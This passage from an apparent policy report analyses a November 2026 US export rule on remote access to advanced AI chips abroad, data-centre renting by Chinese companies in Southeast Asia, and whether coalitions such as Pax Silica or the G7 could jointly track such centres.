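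Sales records could not confirm or dispel the suspicion, and no regulation required Megaspeed to tell BIS who its customers were. Its corporate history would not have settled the matter either. According to press reports, the company separated from a Chinese gaming group in 2023, so a seller that checked only for a Chinese parent company might have found none.

Better records would have helped, but the case also suggests that BIS sometimes fails to act on its suspicions, a problem that a stricter rule alone cannot fix.

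### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

BIS closed a smaller gap before it dealt with renting. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiaries are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy advanced chips for its own data centre without a licence, but apparently it could rent them from another data centre there.

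BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement in *News and Updates* (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS has to enforce a rule that its department may not have wanted.

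The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The main interest is in the Chinese ones, so "Chinese companies" is used here as shorthand. Three kinds of business now need a licence:

- Sellers that know their chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
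- Operators that start giving Chinese companies that much access on chips they already have.
- Anyone who sends advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

According to National Law Review, sellers to American-owned companies in the five countries instead file a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity.

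American-owned buyers are exempt from the five-country licence but not from the limit on renting. Oracle would need a licence to rent Tencent 1,000 H100s in Johor. It would not need one under this rule to rent Tencent the same number in Texas, because those chips have never left the United States. A Chinese company could therefore respond by renting in America, where officials can at least subpoena the operator.

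### From TPP to chips

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre needs 758 of them to cross the threshold of 12 million. Newer equipment requires far fewer chips. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, with 72 chips each, are enough.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 | 790 million | 49,900 | Chips sold to a middle-group country, apart from exempt sales |
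| Licence-free orders, 2025 | 26.9 million | 1,700 | One customer's purchases in a year |
| Remote-access threshold, 2026 | 12 million | 758 | Capacity that Chinese companies can use at one centre or several linked ones |

The old cap is about 66 times the new threshold, but the two count different chips. A Malaysian bank's chips would have counted towards the same allowance as ByteDance's under the 2025 cap, but they do not count towards the 2026 threshold. Reaching the threshold also only triggers a requirement to seek permission from BIS, which decides each application case by case.

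A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by renting from many centres. But BIS adds together "linked" centres that share a workload, even if only a network connects them, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run. It could still spread smaller jobs, such as answering users' questions, across separate centres. However, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate centres, each just below the threshold, to replace the 1 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected them to rent in 2026.

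### Knowing a customer's owners

The duty to apply for a licence depends on what the seller knows, so BIS has set out what a seller must ask. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to an operator in Finland. It must find out how the operator checks its customers, and those checks must cover whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the operator refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

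American export law already treated awareness that something was highly probable as knowledge of it. Now the burden also falls on the seller when a question goes unanswered. An operator can no longer protect its Chinese tenants by citing confidentiality unless it is willing to go without new chips.

Law firms describe the reach of the rule a little differently. According to National Law Review, the licence requirement depends on a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies that Chinese individuals or entities own or control. The difference would matter for a Singapore start-up with a Chinese founder. BIS wants the broader ownership checks partly to catch companies that restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rule. The press has reported something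 similar about Megaspeed's origins.

The rule also covers work done through an intermediary. Jones Day explains that exporters need a licence when a customer uses the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies. ByteDance would therefore not avoid the rule by having a Malaysian software firm rent the chips and train a model on its behalf.

All of this still depends on what the operator says about its own customers. A tenant could give a false name, and the seller would have little way of knowing. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called the rule overdue but said its success would depend on enforcement.

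### Chips already installed

Under the BIS rule, operators that were already giving Chinese companies significant amounts of compute must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect, by 17 February 2027. Those that do not could face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A centre that is under the threshold today will need American permission if it later switches its chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one. BIS treats the switch as an "in-country transfer", even though the chips don't move. For example, a Johor operator would need permission if it lost its Malaysian customers in 2028 and rented Alibaba the servers they had used. Sellers must warn buyers about this rule when they deliver the chips.

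WilmerHale finds BIS's demand on existing operators unclear. BIS did not identify the prohibition from which the 90-day licences would exempt them or define "significant", though the term seems to refer to the 12 million threshold.

The threat works best against operators that plan to keep growing, because they need more American chips. An operator that has filled its building and expects to run it for five years has less to lose. BIS could still put it on the Entity List, which would cut off spare parts and American software.

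### Can BIS regulate a service?

The legal doubt comes from BIS's past advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded many years ago that the department lacked the authority to control such services.

BIS had even lobbied for a law to give it that authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let the agency control foreigners' use of American technology over the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the rule, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its new term begins in January 2027.

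Opponents can argue that BIS would not ask Congress for a power it already has. BIS can reply that it is regulating the end use of exported chips, not computing services as such. Congress has let it control the end uses of exported goods since long before cloud computing existed, and running a data centre that serves Chinese companies is an end use for a chip.

BIS's argument is strongest for new sales, which export licensing has always covered, and weakest for an operator that bought its chips lawfully years ago and merely changes customers. A court could reject BIS's authority over such operators and leave its authority over new sales in place. But courts may never rule on this, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, and companies that depend on BIS for licences rarely want to sue it.

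The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this uncertainty. It would also make it harder for a later administration to argue that BIS never had the power, although BIS could still choose not to use it.

### Was renting already banned?

BIS also says that some renting has been illegal since 2023. The October 2023 rules required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads those words to cover a Chinese company that is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of its compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

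This came as a surprise to much of the industry. When BIS wrote the 2023 rules, it said it was "concerned" that China could get round its controls by renting, and that it was still considering a regulatory response. In 2025, *Throwing Away The Toaster* had concluded from this that the existing controls did not cover renting. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence use, which would hardly have been necessary if the rental itself were illegal.

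Nvidia seems to have been more careful than the public guidance required. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, in July 2026 it told data centre operators that more than half of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, and it cut off about half of its Asian buyers. Nvidia's limit uses the same 50% threshold as BIS's test, but it applies to Chinese customers as a group, while BIS's applies to a single tenant.

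The two tests catch different centres, as these examples show:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%, 9.5 million TPP) | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2,000 H100s | 700 (35%, 11.1 million TPP) | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 (10%, 15.8 million TPP) | No licence needed | Licence needed |

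The older test puts the most pressure on centres that a landlord built for a single Chinese tenant, which were common in Malaysia. Their owners could have been breaking American law for three years without knowing it. BIS may use these possible violations mostly as leverage, since it would be difficult to prosecute companies that had followed its published advice. But owners still have to choose between reporting a violation that may not have been one and staying silent at the risk of losing their supply of chips.

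### Five countries and their reactions

Fedasiuk says Washington chose places where it knew that companies were moving chips on to China or renting them to Chinese developers on a large scale. Thailand, for instance, hosted the Nvidia servers on which Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model, according to the White House. He regards Brazil as the outlier and suggests that its loose rules on disclosing who owns a business may explain its inclusion. Press reports before the release also named Norway and South Africa, but BIS left them out. The rule allows BIS to add countries later.

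The United Arab Emirates, once subject to strict chip licensing, is not on the list. In July 2026 BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, as part of a wider agreement with Washington.

Singapore's trade and digital ministries responded cautiously. They said they were studying the rule, working with affected companies and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singaporean firms, according to Mediafax's *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*. Just before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Officials could then check whether a building's power demand matched its declared chips, but not who was renting them.

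The burden falls unevenly within these countries. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips would be among those affected, while firms that rent from an American cloud provider would notice less. He expects delays of months for new projects. Lenders won't commit until they know when the chips will arrive, and some Malaysian deals had stalled even before the rule came out.

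A Malaysian university could wait months for a licence to buy servers while Amazon filled a nearby data hall without one. The Diffusion Rule had the same bias, which gives governments that worry about depending on foreign clouds a reason to doubt that the policy is only about China.

Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended a pause on its export curbs on some critical minerals, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports.

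### Centres with Chinese chips

The November rule reaches data centres that use American chips but barely affects those filled with Chinese ones, whose operators lose nothing if Nvidia stops selling to them. BIS could in principle claim authority over these centres too, because it presumes that Ascend chips fall under American jurisdiction. Renting the chips to a Chinese company might then require a licence. But an operator that has already ignored the May 2025 warning is unlikely to apply for one, and BIS would have to find the chips before it could penalise anyone.

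The rule makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, who had sometimes avoided the controls by having their chips classified as too weak to be covered. Some designers now need BIS approval before a foreign factory can treat their chips as uncontrolled. This could reduce the number of Chinese-designed chips available for export, but it doesn't affect chips that SMIC makes inside China.

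A strict rule on American chips could push some operators towards Huawei. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace the American ones they would lose. If its production grows, the November rule will cover a smaller share of the problem.

### Acting alone and acting together

Speed is the main advantage of a unilateral rule. The November rule took effect three days after its release, whereas the Dutch needed 217 days to put an agreed control on chipmaking tools into force. No host government could block or weaken the November rule, and it applied at once in Finland and Japan as well as in Malaysia. An agreement with every country that hosts a large data centre would take years, during which operators could move their Chinese customers to countries that had not yet signed.

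The United States can refuse to sell to a foreign operator that won't disclose its records, but it cannot compel disclosure. Malaysian officials can order every data centre in the country to report, and can compare the answers with customs records and electricity bills. Singaporean police can seize documents and arrest people. A host government that shared Washington's concern could also use such powers on a data centre full of Ascend chips, where BIS has no equivalent powers.

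Host governments have stronger reasons to act against diversion than against renting. Diversion harms a country's reputation and usually involves lying to customs officers or suppliers, while renting brings investment, jobs and tax revenue, and Malaysian law does not forbid it. So far Malaysia and Singapore have acted mostly against diversion, and Malaysia's disclosure plan is the closest either has come to acting against renting.

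Policy reversals also make the American approach hard for others to follow. Washington announced caps in January 2025, dropped them in May, did not restrict renting for another 18 months, and then asserted that some of it had already been illegal. A Malaysian official who had built a licensing system around any of these positions would have had to rebuild it. An agreement with host countries would be slower to reach but harder for either side to abandon without notice.

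The November rule allows such an agreement. When BIS reviews a licence for one of the five countries, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS on enforcement. On that basis, BIS could explicitly offer Malaysian companies faster licences in return for the data that Malaysia plans to collect. Singapore's request for trusted access supports this approach. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, but a government that receives only threats has less reason to share what it knows.

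## Could Pax Silica run a joint effort?

A group of governments would need to negotiate and maintain any agreement with host countries. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, is the obvious candidate because it includes most of the chipmaking countries and several hosts. Its members could track Chinese data centres together, but so far they have agreed only on general aims.

### From seven signatories to about 26

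The US State Department launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding Pax Silica Declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from an American think tank. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*.

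Qatar joined on 12 January 2026 (MeriTalk), and the UAE followed. India and Sweden were members by April. Ten more countries signed in one week in June (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). One was the Netherlands, which was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act that week (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The Commission also signed for the EU that week (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

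By then the members also included Germany, Finland, Norway, Greece, Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, and *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, gave 26 in late November. The additional signatory may be Lithuania, whose foreign minister said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026), or Taiwan, which some counts include.

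Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes it as a "nonsignatory partner", and the State Department lists it among the "countries and economies" eligible for Pax Silica projects. This is probably because most members do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan loses little by not signing while membership brings no formal rights. Its absence would matter more if the members set up a body to share confidential findings, because TSMC's production records would be among the most useful evidence.

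In June, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Signing it did not make them members of Pax Silica. Lithuania signed that month, as Kauno diena's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą dirbtinio intelekto srityje* reported, but announced its plan to join the coalition only three months later. The figure of 35 is therefore higher than the number of governments that have agreed to protect anything.

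### The founding declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers topics from mineral refining to AI models in about a page and a half. In the sentence closest to the proposal, the signatories agree that it is important to help one another enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology and vital infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control".

The word "respective" means each government keeps its own policy. If Japan does not restrict chip rental, it has no rental policy to enforce. The signatories also want to "build and deploy" trusted data centres, but make no commitment about anyone else's.

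The Pax Silica text printed at the launch in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy, but the copy on the Lithuanian government's website does not. American officials may have dropped the paragraph to make signing easier, which would suggest that they cared more about the number of members than the exact wording.

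### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day before BIS released its rule on remote access, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Tulsa Today, an Oklahoma news site, reproduces the text. It contains two definitions:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks.
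- **Critical infrastructure** includes the physical and digital systems behind those supply chains, such as ports, communications networks and energy supplies, on which the signatories depend. It qualifies if disruption, hostile control or exposure of its data would cause significant harm.

The text refers to "super intelligence" instead of AI. The White House requires American officials to use the term, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). A footnote explains that for some participants it means "artificial intelligence". The signatories do not name China, but they mention economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", common diplomatic phrases for Chinese conduct.

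The definitions fit some data-centre cases better than others. Smuggling Nvidia servers out of Singapore is clearly an illicit transfer of a sensitive technology. Renting the same servers to ByteDance is harder to classify, because the signatories don't say whose authorisation counts. Washington could call unlicensed renting "misuse", and Singapore could reply that its own law allows it.

A Chinese-owned data centre in Jakarta full of Ascend chips probably falls outside both definitions. The chips are Huawei's, and Indonesia is not a signatory, so the centre would count as critical infrastructure only if one of the ten signatories depended on it. Strider and SCSP most want to track centres like this one.

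In the declaration itself, the ten governments resolve only to establish working groups. The State Department's summary proposes five, on these subjects:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last is the natural place for a tracking effort, although the department has not described its tasks. Israel's government stresses security more. According to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, the groups are to protect critical technologies and infrastructure, and a central aim is to prevent leaks of sensitive knowledge.

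Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign soon afterwards, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cited the Financial Times and Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. None of the four appears to have signed by early December. Some EU governments feared that the American terms were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which also drew on the Financial Times. The dispute over ASML then worsened in the second half of November, which probably made agreement harder.

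### What a tracking effort would need

Strider and SCSP's proposal needs several things that Pax Silica does not yet have.

| Need | What Pax Silica has | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to monitor | A statement that protection is "a shared endeavor" | Absent |
| Channel for findings | A proposed working group on security and resilience | Planned |
| Common controls | Each member's own policies | Absent |
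| Staff | State Department officials, with no known joint secretariat | American only |
| Money | A $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo project, neither meant for data centres | Planned |
| Response to members that break ranks | None | Absent |

The lack of a duty to monitor is Pax Silica's least serious gap. The North Korea monitoring team also works without one, but it can judge conduct against binding UN resolutions. Pax Silica's members have no common rule for judging a data centre, so they would have to write one or only describe what they find.

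The group's very mixed membership would also make it harder to share findings. American agencies are unlikely to share intercepted messages about Chinese companies with all 26 signatories, since one of them, Kazakhstan, also belongs to WAICO, the AI organisation that China launched in July. Even the ten San Francisco signatories have little experience of working together in this area. Only five of them, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, belong to the coalition that restricted exports to Russia. The working group could start with public information, such as a list of buildings, owners and probable chip types, and leave secret material to smaller groups.

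Common export controls look further away. The San Francisco signatories adopted no joint control list and no binding limits on exports to China, as 凤凰网 notes. Pax Silica was partly meant to give partners more access to AI technology. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, India, the UAE and Singapore faced caps on American chips, and the Atlantic Council reports that they objected to their second-tier status. Pax Silica's founders promised trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, and by March 2026 they had attached no licensing requirements to it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many members would see new controls as a return to the restrictions they had recently faced.

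The group could also do little about a member that chose not to cooperate. If a Japanese company sold cooling equipment to a centre that BIS had cut off, the other signatories could complain, but Japan would have broken no promise. The closest thing to a penalty is the threat of exclusion in Washington's draft message of August. But the threat came from Washington alone, and The Standard still counted Kazakhstan in both organisations in late November.

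The Standard also reports that Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing days after signing in San Francisco, and that Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Neither step conflicts with the text, but together they show that two of the most committed members see Pax Silica as compatible with close dealings with China. A tracking effort would have to accommodate that view.

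### The cargo project

The closest thing to monitoring that Pax Silica has planned is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a call for bids, sets out how it should work:

1. Software collects the filings that importers, airlines and shipping lines already submit, compares them and gives each shipment a risk score. Customs, tax and port officials see the anomalies.
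2. AI models examine X-ray images and photographs for signs that a box holds something other than the declared goods, such as the wrong density or quantity.
3. Companies whose goods pass can join a register of trusted shippers and use a customs "Fast Lane".
4. A tamper-proof log, with each entry cryptographically signed, records who held the goods from the freight depot to the destination port.

This could help counter diversion. The X-ray might reveal Nvidia racks in a crate declared as ordinary servers, and the log would make it harder to swap machines on the way. But the log ends at the port, so it can't show whether a server is still in the same building six months later or who is logged in to it. The department mentions tracking goods through to "end-use deployment" as a general aim but doesn't explain how it would do so.

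Panama is also far from the usual route between Taiwan's factories and Johor. The State Department will choose the countries for the second phase after the pilot succeeds, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2026). The department's list of priority countries includes Singapore, Indonesia, Vietnam and the UAE, but not Malaysia or Thailand. Part of the platform's purpose is commercial competition. The department presents it as an alternative to a rival's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform", probably LOGINK, the Chinese state-backed system for shipping data.

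### Has anyone spent the money?

The department offered up to $50 million for both phases of the cargo project, subject to available funds. Bids closed on 20 August, and work was supposed to start on 30 September. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no confirmation by mid-November that anyone had won the contract or begun work. It also reports that the project's public listing showed total funding of $0, which could be a clerical matter. A missing record doesn't prove that there was no award.

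The larger sum is for the Pax Silica Fund. In March the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate $250 million" in foreign aid to the fund, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that Congress had approved any of the money or that the department had spent any. The Senate Appropriations Committee has asked the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but that request is not law.

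Helberg also wants to draw in private and state investors. He described a US-run consortium that would include the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and the state-owned funds Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). The participants would together manage as much as $1 trillion in assets, but they have not pledged that amount to the consortium. The American contribution of $250 million would equal one four-thousandth of it.

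The money is for mines, mineral processing and factories, so even full funding would not pay for analysts to find data centres. Tracking like Epoch AI's would probably take only a small part of the $50 million.

The biggest planned construction project is an industrial hub in the Philippines. It has drawn tens of thousands of protesters and would cover the area of 3,000 football fields, according to Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026). That area is about 4,000 acres, but Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 40,000. Bean also puts the cargo project at $50 billion instead of $50 million, so his figures should be treated with caution.

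### The critics and the defenders

Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, broadly supports Pax Silica. He lists critics' complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He concedes that it has produced few tangible results, and wanted to see firm investments, mineral contracts or construction by its first anniversary in December 2026.

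He still considers it the best-placed small group for keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI. Washington signs a general declaration with all the members and a separate agreement with each, and he thinks this lets it draw on Australian minerals, Korean memory chips and Gulf capital without needing them to agree on everything. The Atlantic Council says the members seem to have been picked for what they can contribute. It thinks the group offers partners a share in a new economic order, which is a more attractive message than telling them not to do business with Beijing. The State Department said at the launch that the initiative was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY.

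These are good arguments for a supply-chain club, but they are also reasons not to have it monitor China. Governments that joined for investment and chips did not agree to report on their Chinese tenants, and some might leave if membership required it. Helberg has been less reassuring to them than his department has. In a January speech at the Hudson Institute, he said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default" and accused its opponents of using dependency "as a leash".

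The complaint that the group is American-centred also matters in practice. Only American companies, non-profits and universities could bid for the cargo project, and State Department officials must approve every foreign participant. If the tracking effort worked the same way, Malaysia might reasonably treat its findings as American claims that other members had merely endorsed. Partners also risk disruption when American governments change. The Biden administration started the Minerals Security Partnership, another supply-chain coalition, in 2022, and the Trump administration set up a new group under a different name three years later.

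Canada's absence matters for tracking because Canada belongs to both the Five Eyes export-enforcement group and the North Korea monitoring team. Mexico's absence matters less here, although factories there assemble many of the servers that American data centres use. Malaysia's absence is more serious for data centres abroad. It is not on The National's June list and has joined WAICO instead.

### The G7 and other possible homes

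The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and the EU takes part in its work. It has more practice than Pax Silica at this kind of cooperation, although its agreements are no more binding and it has no permanent secretariat. Since 2018 its members have shared findings on foreign interference in elections through the Rapid Response Mechanism, which a unit in Canada's foreign ministry coordinates. In 2023 they set up another mechanism to coordinate enforcement of sanctions on Russia, and in 2024 they issued joint guidance for companies on sanctions evasion.

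The G7's weakness is that it includes no Southeast Asian or Gulf host, and neither South Korea nor Taiwan. The table compares the G7 with Pax Silica's San Francisco signatories and two groups that governments could copy or extend.

| Group | Missing chip and tool makers | Southeast Asian or Gulf hosts | Relevant practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco signatories | Taiwan, Netherlands | Singapore, UAE, Qatar | None yet |
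| G7 | Taiwan, South Korea; Netherlands only through the EU | None | Shared findings, joint guidance |
| Export Enforcement Five | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands, Japan | None | Exchange of enforcement records |
| North Korea monitoring team | Taiwan | None | Published joint reports |

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be a poor fit because Russia is a member. European governments are also forming their own groups. In early December the Dutch, German and Swedish leaders, whose countries had been expected to sign in San Francisco, joined a pledge in Paris to build up European AI, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reported that at the same meeting European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said both the United States and China had restricted access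 to advanced technology. The Paris pledge is about building capacity rather than monitoring, but it competes for the same governments' attention.

Dividing the work among several groups looks more workable than giving it all to one. A small team modelled on the North Korea one could publish findings on who owns and supplies each centre, and the Five Eyes enforcement group could handle licence records and suspected smuggling. Pax Silica's security working group could then take the public findings to Singapore, the UAE and the Philippines, which belong to none of the other groups. The Philippines would be a sensible first case, because one of the two overseas centres that Strider identified is there. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027, which would let it invite Canada, France and Italy to join the team without first bringing them into Pax Silica.

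## What could the partners offer host countries instead?

A joint report on a Chinese-owned data centre would be of little use to officials in Manila unless they had another way to get the computing power. Similarly, the United States spent years warning other governments about Huawei's 5G equipment but offered them little as an alternative.

### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

In August 2018 Congress barred US federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE, and Australia shut both companies out of its 5G networks. American officials urged other allies to follow and warned that they might share less intelligence with those that refused.

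The allies then produced several nonbinding joint texts. In May 2019 officials from 32 countries met in Prague, and the Czech chair published the Prague Proposals, advising governments to consider how much influence a foreign state has over a supplier. In January 2020 the EU issued its 5G toolbox, advising member states to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of their networks. That year the State Department also launched the Clean Network, a group of countries and phone companies that were supposed to avoid Chinese suppliers in 5G, cloud services and undersea cables. About 60 countries eventually joined.

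Governments often changed little after signing up. Brazil endorsed the Clean Network's principles in November 2020, then auctioned its 5G frequencies a year later without excluding Huawei. By June 2023 only ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. The number of Pax Silica signatories may also be a poor guide to what they will do.

Removing Chinese network equipment was slow and expensive even for rich countries. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. Washington then cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for the replacement parts. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they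 already had. Ministers expected the restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. In the United States, small rural carriers needed almost $5 billion to replace their Chinese equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and the rest only four years later.

A government can change a data centre's supplier more easily, because operators replace servers after about five years anyway. Data and software are harder to move, however, so the best time to make a competing offer is before construction starts.

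The European Commission now wants to replace the voluntary approach. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components made by suppliers on an EU high-risk list. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including cloud computing, so the EU could eventually apply it to Chinese-run data centres in Europe. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve it first.

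Most poorer countries kept Huawei because its equipment was cheap and Chinese state banks often lent the money to buy it. Many operators already had Huawei's 4G equipment, and early 5G networks ran on top of 4G, so changing supplier could mean replacing the 4G equipment too. No American company made a complete alternative. Huawei's main competitors were Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

According to CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, by the retired ambassador Steve Lang, industry sources still rank Huawei as the world's leading telecoms supplier even when its home market is excluded. Lang adds that American public lenders have made no significant difference to sales in third countries since the Clean Network.

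Malaysia, now the main host of chips rented by Chinese customers, took little notice when American and EU envoys cautioned it in 2023 against giving Huawei a role in 5G. U Mobile, which won the right to build the country's second 5G network, later chose Huawei and ZTE as suppliers.

### What China offers

China's AI offer resembles its 5G offer, with free software added. Chinese developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*) that China can often also supply the infrastructure, free or at a much lower price. She warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries rely on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones.

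The estimates that Global Times cited imply that a 20-megawatt data centre would cost about $120 million to build in China and $200 million in the United States. A Chinese builder might not save as much in Laos or Kenya, where it would have to import much of the equipment. Even so, a finance ministry would have to take a difference of that size seriously.

Chinese companies can also sell most of the surrounding system. Lang describes large investments by Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei in cloud services in Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The satellite internet company Qianfan has reportedly reached deals with Brazil, Malaysia, Thailand and Kazakhstan. A government that buys its phone network, cloud and data centre from Chinese companies, as some Digital Silk Road customers do, has fewer contracts to manage and one set of lenders to deal with.

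The weak point in China's offer is Huawei's chip shortage. Huawei has enough chips for a few showpiece centres abroad, but not for an industry the size of Johor's. That may not matter to a country that wants a modest national data centre for government records and a translation service, but it will matter to one that wants to attract OpenAI or Microsoft.

### WAICO and the countries in both camps

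China added a diplomatic organisation to this offer in 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). The countries included Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Russia. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and work on "international cooperation and global governance in AI", according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization*. Its stated aims include common rules and a narrower digital divide between rich and poor countries, but not supplying chips or loans.

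WAICO membership gives a country like Kazakhstan a say it would not have in a group led by Washington or Brussels. Its AI minister said the country wanted to help shape international rules and attract investment, and it has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Kazakhstan is also planning a "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt, for which it needs chips. It had joined Pax Silica the month before.

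Qatar helped to found WAICO in July, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November and secured a large American chip deal eight days later. Washington had drafted a threat to exclude countries from Pax Silica but evidently did not apply it to Qatar, and other host governments will have noticed. The partners would probably do better to compete for particular data centres than to make countries choose a side, because a government that can belong to both groups has no reason to leave either.

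### The American packages

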